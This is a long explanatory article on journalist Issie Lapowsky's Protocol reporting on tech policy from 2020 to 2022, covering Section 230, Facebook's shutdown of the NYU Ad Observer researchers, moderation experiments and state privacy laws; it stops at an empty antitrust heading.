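# Issie Lapowsky's Protocol coverage of tech policy fights, 2020–2022

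## Who Issie Lapowsky is and what Protocol covered

Issie Lapowsky is an independent journalist in Philadelphia who writes about technology, politics and public policy. She was a senior reporter and later chief correspondent at Protocol, a news site about the technology industry that published from February 2020 to November 2022. Lawfare described her assignment there as "the intersection of technology, politics, and national affairs", which included the debate among American politicians over who should set the rules for companies like Facebook, Google and Twitter.

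She had started covering the subject as a senior writer at the technology magazine WIRED. Longform's *Issie Lapowsky* lists a July 2018 profile of Jonathan Albright, a media scholar whose research had uncovered a large political misinformation campaign, and a 2017 history of the federal disaster agency FEMA that she wrote with four colleagues. The New York radio station WNYC had her on air several times in 2018, including in September to discuss Facebook and Twitter's appearance before Congress. She had also been a staff writer at the business magazine Inc. and a contributor at CBS, according to *Issie Lapowsky, Protocol*, a June 22, 2021 episode of the podcast Coffee with Journalist.

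That episode still introduced her as a senior reporter, so her promotion to chief correspondent probably came later. Neither Tech Policy Press' *Issie Lapowsky* nor her biography at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, includes the date she left Protocol, and it is unclear whether she was still on staff when the site closed. She has since written for publications including The New York Times, Fast Company, Bloomberg Businessweek and Politico.

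Her recent work has moved toward AI. On January 15, 2026, Omidyar Network (2026) named her one of nine Reporters in Residence, to spend six months reporting, with full editorial control, on how AI is shaping society and how people exercise power through it. *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)* advertised $8,000 a month plus $2,000 for travel, or $50,000 in total.

### Protocol, 2020–2022

Protocol belonged to Robert Allbritton, the Washington media owner behind the political news site Politico. He wanted it to do for technology what Politico had done for Washington. According to the founding statement quoted in Scire and Benton's *Protocol — think Politico, but for tech — launches into a crowded space* (2020), technology had become "a global power center akin to any nation's capital". The site went live on February 5, 2020. Its stories that morning included one on the app that had failed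 in the Iowa Democratic caucuses (Washingtonian, *First Look*, 2020).

The executive editor, Tim Grieve, promised news for "decision-makers in tech, business and public policy" (Benton, 2020). So Protocol was writing both for people who might soon face new rules and for people who might write them. Digiday's *‘Hug them close and punch them in the nose’* gives the fullest account of how the newsroom understood this, based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former staff members and others who knew the company. The theory was that Google and Facebook were full of unknown people with as much influence as senators, and that a publication that identified them would become required reading. Allbritton's catchphrase, as a former employee remembered it, was that Protocol would "hug them close and punch them in the nose at the same time".

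That was difficult because technology companies have much less reason than politicians to talk to reporters, especially one who has just written something damaging. A political reporter can stop a senator in a hallway, and a rival party usually has a reason to talk. The staff also disagreed about how aggressive the coverage should be. Grieve, who had no background in technology journalism, preferred to help business leaders understand the industry and was wary of coverage he considered "opinionated", but some of the reporters he had hired wanted to investigate. Digiday reported that Protocol shelved its plans for an investigative team and then laid off the two reporters it had hired for it.

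Those two were among 13 people who lost their jobs in April 2020, eleven weeks after the launch. About ten of the 13 were reporters and editors, out of a newsroom of roughly 25, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Protocol layoffs raise some troubling questions* (2020). Management blamed the pandemic. It also postponed the paid subscription products that were supposed to supplement advertising revenue, as they did at Politico. Protocol therefore relied on advertising, and technology companies were important advertisers. This arrangement is ordinary for a trade publication, but it was awkward for a newsroom that had promised tough coverage of its subjects.

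In late August 2021 the German publisher Axel Springer agreed to buy Politico and Protocol together for more than a billion dollars, according to CJR. Protocol, which had operated separately from Politico, then became part of Politico Media Group. Roush, in *Protocol revenue was declining in 2022, below projections*, relayed revenue figures of $2.1 million for 2020, $5.4 million for 2021 and $4.8 million for 2022, when the company had forecast more than $13 million. According to CNN's report on the closure, carried by the local station KRDO, technology companies' financial troubles had made it harder to sell them advertising.

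Protocol shut down in the same year that its president had talked of adding 25 positions. Axios' *Protocol, the tech-focused website from Politico, to shutter* (2022) reported that Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, told staff on November 15 that the company was winding the site down, which affected around 60 people. The website stopped publishing on November 17, and The Fix's *Weekly Digest* (2022) reported that the main newsletter would run into December.

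### The ideas behind the fights

Much of the reporting is written for readers with some knowledge of Section 230, the 1996 US law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post and for removing material in good faith. If a customer posts a false and damaging review of a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the customer but generally not the review site. If the site then removes the review in good faith because it finds it objectionable, the customer generally can't win damages from the site for doing so. A site that removes some posts is still protected from liability for the others, although politicians sometimes talk as if it isn't. The law has exceptions, notably for federal crimes and intellectual property, and a company remains responsible for material it creates itself.

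By March 2021 both Donald Trump and Joe Biden had called for repealing Section 230, as Lawfare's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of Section 230 Reform* (2021) noted, but for nearly opposite reasons. Trump complained that platforms removed too much, especially from conservatives, while Biden complained that they could spread falsehoods without consequences. Repeal would not have resolved Trump's complaint, because the First Amendment separately restricts the government's power to tell private companies what to publish.

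Content moderation, the everyday activity behind this dispute, consists of a platform's decisions to remove, label, demote or allow what users and advertisers post. Its definition can be partisan. Inserra (2024), in *A Guide to Content Moderation for Policymakers*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, defined it as the policies and practices companies use "to express their own preferences" and to build the online space that suits their interests. That wording makes moderation a form of the company's own speech, which is most of the way to Inserra's conclusion that government should stay out. Someone who thinks of a large platform as more like a telephone network would reject that premise but could still accept the plainer definition above.

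Antitrust law deals with market power, so it could apply to a platform even if nobody objected to its moderation. US law allows a company to be big, or even to have a monopoly, but not to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals. The government can also block or undo mergers that substantially reduce competition. These rules are awkward to apply to platforms. Many charge users nothing, so a regulator can't simply point to higher prices and has to show some other harm, such as worse privacy or more expensive advertising. Some also sell their own products in marketplaces they run. The Justice Department, which sued Google in October 2020, shares enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which sued Facebook that December over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

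The word "algorithm" causes the most confusion, because lawmakers used it for two different things. A personalized algorithm is software that uses information about a person to choose or rank what they see, as when Facebook decides which friends' posts to put at the top of a user's feed. An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps make, decisions about things like loans, jobs or housing. A bad ranking may mislead or upset someone, and the effects may be serious across millions of people. But the moment of harm is hard to identify, whereas a wrongly refused mortgage is a definite loss to an identifiable applicant.

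The remedies therefore differ. For a feed, a legislator might require the company to explain its ranking or let users turn personalization off. Turning personalization off wouldn't help a loan applicant, because the lender's calculation depends on the applicant's finances. For loan decisions, the usual proposal is an impact assessment, a documented study of how a system performs and whom it may harm, done before or during its use. The categories overlap. Software that picks which users see a job ad works much like software that ranks a feed, but it also affects who gets to apply.

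### The period in outline

Protocol's short life covered an unusually crowded stretch of technology politics.

- On November 3, 2020, Biden defeated Trump in the presidential election. Trump refused to accept the result and used social media to spread false claims of fraud.
- On January 6, 2021, Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol while Congress was certifying that result. Facebook and Twitter suspended his accounts within days.
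- On January 20, 2021, Biden took office, with Democrats narrowly in control of both houses of Congress.
- On March 25, 2021, the chief executives of Facebook, Google and Twitter testified to a House committee, their companies' first appearance before Congress since the attack.
- Between May and September 2021, Florida and Texas enacted laws restricting how platforms could moderate content.
- In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories from internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, had leaked. She made her identity public on October 3 and testified to the Senate two days later.
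- During 2022 the main federal bills on competition and privacy stalled. None had become law when Protocol stopped publishing.

### Who covered what, and what survives

Lapowsky was one of several people on this beat, and the line-up changed. Emily Birnbaum joined the Washington bureau from The Hill in March 2020 (Ahmed, 2020, *Protocol expands DC and NY bureau with two new hires*). She covered technology policy for a year, then left to write about technology lobbying for Politico, starting on April 5, 2021 (Roush, 2021, *Politico hires Protocol’s Birnbaum*). Protocol was rebuilding its policy team around the time she left, and hired Kate Cox from the technology site Ars Technica as an editor (Roush, 2021, *Protocol hires Cox as editor on policy team*). A week after Birnbaum started at Politico, Ben Brody arrived from Bloomberg News, where he had covered technology policy, including antitrust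 and Section 230, since 2017 (Roush, 2021, *Protocol hires Bloomberg’s Brody to cover tech policy*).

The last relevant hire was Kate Kaye, who came from Digiday in October 2021 as a senior reporter on artificial intelligence and data (Ahmed, 2021, *Protocol taps Kaye as senior reporter*). These dates help avoid crediting Lapowsky with everything Protocol published on policy. An unsigned copy of an antitrust story from 2022 could easily be Brody's, and one about AI could be Kaye's. But the assignments probably weren't rigid, so a story's subject doesn't prove who wrote it.

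Bylines are hard to check because Protocol's own pages, including its author pages, no longer turn up in ordinary searches. Individual stories survive where someone else copied them. Protocol's *Platforms vs. PhDs* (2021), for example, is still available through an institute at George Washington University. It is a first-person account of the dispute between Facebook and New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the platform. It begins with the reporter on the phone to one of those researchers, Laura Edelson, who is close to panic over something Facebook has just told the reporter.

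On a Lawfare podcast in spring 2021, Lapowsky discussed the March hearing with the hosts Evelyn Douek and Quinta Jurecic. Lawfare's summary mentions the awkward moments when chief executives had to answer complicated questions with a yes or no, and Brookings' *Issie Lapowsky on congressional oversight of Big Tech* (2021) adds that the conversation covered the platforms' struggle to contain far-right extremism. The June episode of Coffee with a Journalist covered where her best stories and ideas came from, what made Protocol's coverage different, and how many times someone pitching a story could reasonably follow up.

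The surviving record of Lapowsky's work may make her beat look more concerned with researchers and content moderation, and less with the daily business of Washington, than it was. A university institute had an obvious reason to preserve a story about platforms and academics, and podcast hosts who specialize in online speech asked her about moderation. No one had a similar reason to preserve a routine story about a committee vote.

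## How platforms made and enforced their own rules

Section 230 and the First Amendment let American platforms decide most things for themselves, including who may post, who may advertise and who may study the results. Lapowsky's fullest surviving story about a company using that freedom is *Platforms vs. PhDs*, which Protocol published on March 19, 2021. Techdirt's commentary *Privacy Laws Giving Big Internet Companies A Convenient Excuse* quotes the story at length and credits it to her.

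### The Ad Observer dispute

The dispute grew out of data that Facebook had offered voluntarily. The company keeps a public archive of political ads, and it invited Laura Edelson, then a PhD candidate at New York University (NYU), and her colleague Damon McCoy to be early testers of an automated way to search it. They soon noticed that the archive didn't include who each ad was aimed at. Edelson cited a 2020 Trump campaign ad in which nobody answers 911 calls because of "defunding of the police department". The campaign had targeted it at married women in the suburbs. "I think that's relevant context to understanding that ad," she told Lapowsky.

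To get around the gap, the researchers used Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers installed. When Facebook showed a volunteer an ad, the extension copied the ad and its "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanation and sent both to NYU. With enough volunteers, the researchers could infer which groups an advertiser was trying to reach. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension twice before recommending it. According to Mozilla's *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*, the extension collected no personal posts or information about the volunteer's friends. Volunteers could add demographic details about themselves, but that option was off by default. Mozilla wasn't a neutral judge, since it had promoted the tool, but anyone could check the code.

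Facebook's rules prohibit scraping, which means collecting data automatically instead of through access the company provides. Edelson disputed that the extension was scraping, because it only recorded ads that a person was already looking at. Facebook disagreed, and two weeks before the 2020 election it sent her and McCoy a cease-and-desist letter. The letter also told them to take down the results of their earlier research, according to *Researchers, NYU, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook's Effort to Squelch Independent Research*, a statement from the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represent them.

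When Lapowsky asked about the letter, Facebook told her that Ad Observer had scraped data from users who had never consented, and that the NYU team was publishing it for anyone to download. "If this is true, this is my nightmare," Edelson told Lapowsky. It would have been a serious failure for people who study privacy.

The people who hadn't consented were advertisers. Their data consisted of the names and profile pictures of public pages that ran political ads, along with the ads themselves. Lapowsky returned to the point that August, writing that the ads were "by definition already public" and that Facebook stored the advertisers' information in its own archive. *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* (Carroll, 2021) quoted the passage. In CJR's *Facebook's excuses for shutting down research ring hollow* (2021), Edelson said the advertisers' names were "technically speaking,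 Facebook user names" and added, "We think they are public, and Facebook is saying they are not."

Facebook's claim about non-consenting users seems misleading, though Techdirt called it false. Advertisers do have accounts, and the researchers hadn't asked their permission. But most people who heard the claim would have thought of Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm that acquired data on more than 80 million people through a seemingly harmless Facebook app, which collected information about its users' friends without their consent. That scandal led to Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019.

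Facebook had a better argument against publishing targeting data at all. Steve Satterfield, speaking for the company, told Lapowsky that publishing it could let outsiders work out private facts about people who responded to an ad. For example, if a campaign aimed an ad at people interested in diabetes treatment and a man commented on it under his own name, anyone who saw the comment and the targeting data could guess something about his health.

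This objection applies at least partly to Ad Observer. The extension ignored likes and comments, but the researchers had put what it collected in a public database, and someone else could have looked up the comments on those ads. It is hard to estimate how often this would have exposed anyone, because much targeting is as broad as an age range and a state. The risk is a reason to control who sees the data, which can be done without withholding it from researchers.

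Facebook's *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021) said the company had invited the NYU team to use targeting data from the 2020 elections on its own research platform. It said this data was more comprehensive than what the team had scraped, and that the team had declined. However, the data covered only the 90 days before Election Day. Platformer's *Facebook scrapes some researchers* reported that, according to researchers, they had to use a laptop supplied by Facebook and couldn't run their own analysis tools on the data. The data also left out ads seen by fewer than 100 people, which are the ads a researcher looking for deceptive messages aimed at tiny audiences would most want.

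The technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook's FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* that Facebook was right about the core issue but got the implementation and public relations "almost completely wrong".

Rebekah Tromble, who directs the George Washington University institute that preserved part of Lapowsky's story, told Lapowsky that the law should give researchers a safe harbor, protecting them when they scrape data as long as they respect users' privacy. She thought the NYU team did. She was happy to advocate for projects that relied on scraping, but said her institute couldn't fund them because its obligations to the university and its funders "mean we have to proceed with caution".

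A company's terms of service could deter research that the company had never challenged. A white paper from Columbia University found that journalists and researchers had changed their investigations, and sometimes abandoned important ones, for fear of liability. The paper proposed a safe harbor much like Tromble's, limited to projects that respect users' privacy and don't damage the platforms' services. Techdirt was wary of special exceptions for academics because the companies would still control the data. It preferred to let users decide what to share, which is roughly what Ad Observer's volunteers had done.

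### The shutdown and the official reaction

On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, pages, apps and platform access. Clark, a product management director, wrote that the company had acted to stop scraping "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order".

Ad Observer, the target of the shutdown, kept working because it ran in volunteers' browsers and didn't need the researchers' accounts. The shutdown interrupted Ad Observatory, a separate project that helped journalists and academics analyze the ad data that Facebook itself released. Edelson said it also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got data through NYU, according to CJR's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules* (2021). Carroll pointed out that the shutdown came hours after Edelson had told Facebook that she and McCoy were studying disinformation about the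 January 6 attack. Facebook had been threatening to act since October, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

Facebook's reference to the FTC caused the most trouble. Edelman (2021) wrote in *Facebook's Reason for Banning Researchers Doesn't Hold Up* that Facebook had "made it seem like the company's hands were tied". Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton professor of computer science and law, replied that the 2019 order restricted how Facebook shared users' information, not what users chose to share themselves. Facebook then argued more narrowly that the order required it to have a privacy program, which the researchers had breached. But Facebook had written the program's rules and could have included an exception.

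On August 5, Samuel Levine, acting director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, publicly told Mark Zuckerberg that the order left Facebook free to make exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest". He also complained that Facebook had invoked the order without telling his staff, though it had promised the week before to keep them informed of significant developments. He wrote that he hoped the company wasn't using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

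But Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, told CJR it was "blindingly obvious" that the project increased Facebook's risk under the order. He and Levine can both be right, because being allowed to make an exception would not have protected Facebook if something then went wrong. The company would have had to explain any leak to a regulator that had already fined it $5 billion. Mayer responded that Facebook could simply have asked the FTC for guidance, which he called routine. Tromble had noticed the same caution inside the platforms. In a paper CJR quoted, she wrote that "risk-averse corporate lawyers" tended to win arguments over sharing data because they feared liability, not because they saw research as a threat.

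Three Democratic senators, Amy Klobuchar, Chris Coons and Mark Warner, wrote to Zuckerberg on August 6 (US Senate, 2021). They asked whether the "non-consenting 'users'" were advertisers, other individuals or both, a question Lapowsky's March story had already answered. They also asked why Facebook's research data left out ads with small audiences.

The ban on Edelson and McCoy was still in place at the time of a later interview, WHYY's *How external researchers struggle to understand the 'black box' of Facebook*. "I used to say it was us and Trump but now — it's just us," Edelson said. The ban doesn't seem to have hurt her career. She served for a year as chief technologist of the Justice Department's antitrust division and joined the faculty at Northeastern University, according to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *Laura Edelson*.

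### Researcher access since then

Outside researchers had less access to platform data in 2025 than when Lapowsky wrote her story. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues reported in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that most platforms offered researchers little or no access through APIs, which let one program request data from another. Meta, formerly Facebook, had closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking how posts spread. X, formerly Twitter, had ended affordable access for academics and told some of them to delete the data they held or pay $42,000 a month.

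(Their paper also says that Facebook sued the NYU project. The contemporary accounts describe a cease-and-desist letter and disabled accounts, not a lawsuit.)

The access researchers still have to platform data comes with conditions. *Data's going dark*, by the whistleblower support group Psst, notes that many researchers consider CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, incomplete and less transparent than CrowdTangle. It also says that TikTok makes researchers work inside its own restrictive computing environment. Psst attributes the change partly to AI, because companies that train models want large amounts of text, which gives platforms a new reason to charge for data they once gave away.

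Official access can also produce bad research. Academics in Social Science One, a data-sharing partnership with Facebook, waited almost two years for their data. They had produced several papers before it emerged that the data was missing nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Outsiders had no independent data to check Facebook's against. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate, but they warned that similar problems could recur under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms. A tool like Ad Observer is valuable partly because it can catch such errors.

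### Who may post and who may advertise

Protocol also covered rules that affected far more people than a few academics. Other publications confirm Lapowsky's byline on the Spotify story below, but a colleague may have written the other stories.

When the Taliban took over Afghanistan in August 2021, platforms had to decide whether to treat its accounts as those of a government or a terrorist group. Protocol reported on the response of Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies deal with terrorist content. On August 24, Tech Against Terrorism (2021) recommended that companies remove or restrict material the Taliban produced, because several governments and international bodies had designated the group and because it used indiscriminate violence against civilians. In its *August 2021 Update* (2021), the organization announced that its Terrorist Content Analytics Platform, which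 alerts companies to terrorist material, now included official Taliban content. It had already planned to expand the platform's coverage, but events in Afghanistan sped that up.

This matters most for small companies, which rarely employ anyone who can judge the legal status of an armed group. Tech Against Terrorism generally advised platforms to follow the designation lists of democratic states, but a group's status isn't always clear from those lists. The United States, for example, had imposed terrorism sanctions on the Afghan Taliban but had never put it on the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organizations. A small platform that acted on every alert would in practice be adopting Tech Against Terrorism's judgment about which groups count as terrorist.

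In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal revealed that Facebook's cross-check program gave prominent users' posts special review and let some of those users break rules that the company enforced against everyone else. Facebook then asked its Oversight Board, an outside body it had created to review its moderation decisions and advise it when rules were hard to apply, how the program should work. The board published its answer in December 2022, after Protocol had closed.

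Advertising rules are harder to see from outside, because people rarely learn about ads that a platform refused. In July 2022, a month after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, Protocol reported on Meta's and Google's limits on advertising by abortion-rights groups. According to Femia (2025), writing for the digital-rights group EFF, Meta classifies US ads that discuss, debate or advocate for or against abortion as "social issue" ads. Advertisers need Meta's authorization to run them and must attach a disclaimer. Ads that mainly promote a product or service need neither, so a clinic should be able to advertise its opening hours without these steps, but it may have to complete them if it adds a line about a new state ban.

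MSI Reproductive Choices (2024), an abortion provider with a stake in the issue, argued that the platforms' restrictions kept accurate medical information from people in many countries, while Meta ran anti-abortion ads that contained disinformation and received millions of views. Both could happen under the same rule because authorization establishes who is behind an ad but doesn't guarantee that the ad is true.

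Spotify restricted political ads by advertiser rather than by subject. On May 23, 2022, Lapowsky reported that the company was bringing back political ads in the United States. It had suspended them in early 2020, saying that it couldn't yet "responsibly validate and review this content". She based the story on a company presentation and a marketing email, according to City AM's *Spotify brings back political ads*, and a Spotify spokesperson confirmed it. Only candidates, elected officials, parties and political action committees could buy the ads. The ads would run in podcasts but not in the free music service, and podcasters could refuse them. Spotify's political sales team had tripled in two years, according to the summary of her story in PodMov Daily's *Will Spotify Mix Political Ads and CTA Cards?*

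Spotify also offered advertisers "contextual targeting", which uses AI to place ads in podcasts that are discussing a relevant issue. Because it relies on the podcast's subject, it needs less information about the listener than Facebook's targeting does. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, criticized Spotify for bringing the ads back without a public library of them. Facebook did have such an archive, though Edelson had been frustrated that it left out how ads were targeted.

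### Testing videos and warnings

Platforms can also try to influence what people believe or post without removing anything. Protocol covered two experiments that tested this approach, and both found real but small effects.

The first study came from academic psychologists and Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies online threats. It tested "prebunking", or teaching people to recognize a manipulative technique before they meet it. The researchers made short videos about five techniques: emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. They reasoned that people who argue about facts may still accept a lesson in how manipulation works. "If you tell people what's true and false, a lot of people will dispute," Jon Roozenbeek, the lead author, told Reuters in *Google to roll out anti-disinformation campaign in some EU countries*.

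Six of the seven experiments were controlled online studies with about 6,400 participants in total. For the seventh, Jigsaw bought ad space on YouTube and showed a video to around 5.4 million Americans who watched political news there. Almost a million watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube asked some of the viewers, and a control group that hadn't seen the video, to identify the technique in a sample post. About 22,000 people answered. The videos improved recognition by about 5 percent on average, with a median gap of about 18 hours between watching and answering. Beth Goldberg, Jigsaw's head of research, was pleased with the results across different kinds of people. "It even worked for people who are very receptive to bullshit," she told Protocol. WARC's *Google's plan to 'inoculate' against disinformation* reprinted the remark.

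The YouTube test is still unusual. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques*, van der Linden (2026) acknowledged that most prebunking studies take place in laboratory conditions, but he also cited meta-analyses that found a significant benefit. He co-wrote the 2022 study, so he is partly judging his own work. The main weakness of the YouTube result is that it measured recognition in a quiz the next day, and someone who can name a false dichotomy then may still share one a month later.

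Google expanded the idea before anyone had answered that question. Its next campaign, in Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, used videos about hostile claims made about Ukrainian refugees. Jigsaw expected 55 million impressions in a month, roughly the three countries' combined population, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's summary of Protocol's story. An impression is one showing of an ad, so the number of people reached would have been smaller. The American experiments also couldn't show that videos about a specific, heated local dispute would work as well as general lessons.

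Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted studies of ways to nudge users toward better behavior. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue more broadly that this type of research draws attention away from the design of the platforms. Their objection doesn't make the Jigsaw result wrong, but it helps explain why a platform would rather test a video than a change to its recommendations.

Researchers at NYU ran the second experiment independently of the platform, to test whether a warning could reduce hate speech without a suspension. The Benton Institute (2021) listed Protocol's story about the experiment on November 22, 2021, ten days after one about Facebook telling employees to avoid the words "discrimination" and "bias".

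*Short of Suspension* (2021) describes the design, which the researchers registered before collecting results. They found about 4,300 Twitter users who had used hateful language and who followed an account that Twitter had recently suspended. They assigned each user to one of six versions of a warning or to a control group that received none. Each warning was a single public tweet, from an account with no more than 100 followers, telling the user that someone they followed had been suspended, apparently for hateful language. The versions varied in how legitimate and credible the sender seemed and in how serious the consequences of suspension sounded.

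A single warning cut the share of a user's tweets that contained hateful language by up to 10 percent. The reduction is relative, so a 10 percent cut would take someone from 20 hateful tweets out of 200 to about 18. Respectful, legitimate-sounding messages seemed to work best, but *Short of Suspension* reports no strong evidence that one type worked better than another. The effect lasted for about a week, according to *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

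A warning from Twitter itself might have had more effect, since Twitter could carry out the threat, or less, if users had come to ignore official notices. The experiment could not show which, and it covered only people who followed a suspended account. Repeating it would now be harder, because it depended on collecting tweets from thousands of users, and X has since ended the affordable academic access that made such work practical.

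## Congress, the states and the Biden White House

The safe harbor that Rebekah Tromble wanted for researchers would have required a new law. In 2021 Congress held many hearings about technology companies but passed very little, while states and cities moved faster. Protocol reported on the states and cities that August, in a story written by Ben Brody alone, not Lapowsky, according to the Living Library, a site that reprinted part of it.

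### State laws and the federal privacy bill

Brody began *How local governments are scaring tech companies* with food delivery in New York City. Restaurant owners there had backed a permanent cap on the fees that apps like Uber Eats charge them, a ban on listing restaurants without permission, and a requirement that apps share customer information with restaurants that ask for it. "New York City can't wait for the federal government to maybe act," said Andrew Rigie, who runs the city's restaurant and nightlife association. San Francisco had passed its own permanent fee cap in June.

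Brody found the same pattern in gig work, facial recognition, app store fees, content moderation and the right to repair devices. Some local rules were strict, and others conflicted with each other. Under the customer-data rule, for example, a city can order an app to share information that a privacy law elsewhere requires it to protect. Companies were worried enough to ask Congress to overrule the states and set one national standard.

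Protocol's later story *The real action for tech regulation is far from Washington, D.C* followed some of these efforts into new legislative sessions. Arizona had arguably come closest of any state to passing an app store bill, and California had passed a law protecting workers from unsafe quotas. Axios' *The state tech policy battles that will rage in 2022* (2022) suggested that states could regulate tech more easily than Congress because companies had more trouble lobbying individual states and technology policy was often less partisan there.

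California passed a broad privacy law in 2018. Virginia and Colorado followed in 2021, and more than 20 other states introduced bills. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *State influence on the path to a federal US privacy law* (2021), the competing privacy bills in Washington overlapped in many respects but differed on a few important details, and Congress was busy with the pandemic and infrastructure. Two disagreements were the main obstacles to a federal law.

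One dispute was over preemption, or whether a federal law would override state laws. Companies wanted a federal law to do so because a single set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty. Privacy advocates generally wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. Otherwise, Californians might lose rights they already had, and no state could respond to a new technology until Congress did.

The other dispute over a federal privacy law was whether individuals could sue a company that broke it, or only regulators and state attorneys general could. Regulators have limited staff and may have other priorities. But a privacy violation can affect millions of people, so even small damages per person can add up to an enormous claim. Illinois lets people sue over the misuse of their biometric data, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a facial recognition case there. Advocates saw the settlement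 as proof that lawsuits worked, while businesses saw it as a reason not to allow them under a federal law.

The obvious compromise was for companies to accept some lawsuits in return for a national standard. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a bill based on that compromise, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The Washington Post's *House panel set to advance privacy bill, striking a long-awaited grand bargain* (2022) described the compromise as ending years of lawmakers avoiding hard decisions. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws and let individuals sue after a two-year delay. California Democrats objected that it would weaken their state's protections, and the full House never voted on it.

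The states' activity was supposed to put pressure on Congress, since every new law made the companies' complaint about a patchwork of state laws more convincing. But in September 2024, Axios' *Statehouses are staying busy on tech policy* reported that Congress still hadn't followed the states. By then state legislators had become better at writing technology bills and were learning from each other.

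### Questioning Mark Warner about Section 230

Lapowsky's own reporting is much easier to find on Section 230. On March 22, 2021, three days before the chief executives' House hearing, she and Emily Birnbaum interviewed Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, at an online Protocol event. Protocol published their story "Mark Warner is ready to fight for Section 230 reform" the same day.

Warner had introduced the SAFE TECH Act in February with two other Democrats, Mazie Hirono and Amy Klobuchar. *Warner, Hirono, Klobuchar Announce the SAFE TECH Act to Reform Section 230* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2021) argued that Section 230, which was meant to encourage moderation, had instead given companies "sweeping immunity" even when they ignored obvious misuse.

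The Safe Tech Act would have kept Section 230 but made large exceptions to it. According to Leadership Connect's *Experts discuss Safe Tech Act with Sen. Mark Warner*, Section 230 would no longer have covered ads or other paid content. The section also wouldn't have blocked lawsuits over civil rights violations, stalking, harassment or wrongful death, or requests for a court order telling a platform to stop doing something.

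A more technical change would have made Section 230 an "affirmative defense", which a defendant has to raise and prove. Websites can often use Section 230 to get a lawsuit dismissed at the start, before the expensive stage in which each side must hand over evidence. With the change, a site that would eventually win might be unable to afford the case. Lapowsky told Warner that many critics said this part of the bill gutted the law's main purpose, and asked why he had included it.

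Techdirt's *Senator Mark Warner Doesn't Seem To Understand Even The Very Basic Fundamentals* transcribed an exchange between Warner and Lapowsky. Warner said that a company shouldn't be able to "flash your 'get-out-of-jail' Section 230 card" before a court had considered the merits. When Lapowsky described Section 230 as a way to encourage good-faith moderation while protecting companies that made mistakes, he said that they had "a fundamental disagreement". She started to say that this wasn't her position, and Warner then asked her colleague Emily whether there were other questions.

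Techdirt, which strongly opposed the bill, praised Lapowsky's questions as exactly right. She was putting the critics' case to the bill's sponsor, as an interviewer should, so the exchange doesn't show that she opposed the bill herself.

The reporters were most successful when they asked about small companies, because Warner had no ready answer. Birnbaum asked whether he had consulted smaller platforms, which couldn't absorb legal costs as Facebook could, and he responded by talking about the largest companies. Lapowsky pointed out that the First Amendment protects much of the moderation Warner was complaining about, so Facebook and Google could pay lawyers to win those cases without Section 230. A small site might not have the money to see a case through.

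Lapowsky also asked about the exception for paid content, which critics thought was broad enough to cover web hosting. For example, if a local news site pays a company to host its pages and someone sues over an article, the hosting company might lose its protection because the news site paid it. The hosting company would then have a reason to drop any customer who published something controversial. Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Mark Warner Says His Section 230 Bill Is Crafted With Help* (2021) quotes Senator Ron Wyden, one of the law's original authors, who feared that paid services would "purge their networks of any controversial speech".

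Warner responded by asking Lapowsky what she thought should happen to Armslist, a website for gun sales. He had also brought up Grindr, a dating app that a man's former partner had used to harass him. Both companies had successfully invoked Section 230. These are hard cases for defenders of the law, but they don't justify an exception that reaches every web host. Warner had a stronger argument about fraudulent ads, because a platform that accepts payment for an ad can check it first and still profits if it doesn't.

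He told the reporters that his staff was in "regular contact" with people in the industry, including at Facebook and Google. Broadband Breakfast reported in its headline that the companies were helping to craft his bill, a stronger claim than his quoted words support. By the end, he said he was open to talking to smaller platforms too.

Perault (2021) argued in *Section 230 Reform* that the exception for ads would protect the biggest advertising businesses from competition, because a new rival would face the same legal risks with far less money. Perault had been a public policy director at Facebook, so his argument warrants some caution. Still, the difference in resources was real. By his figures, Facebook had more than 50,000 employees and Reddit had roughly 700.

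Warner also said at the event that he expected a Republican to join the bill soon, Bose (2021) reported in *Top Democrat speaks to Biden staff about key internet law*. That seems to have been too optimistic. *Legislation to Reform Section 230 Reintroduced in the Senate, House* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2023) named seven sponsors, all Democrats. Republicans in Congress have more often proposed repealing Section 230. Shortly before the law's thirtieth anniversary in February 2026, Representative Harriet Hageman introduced a bill that Techdirt described as a repeal. The law was still in force at the anniversary, and Inserra (2026) defended it in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*.

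### The House antitrust package

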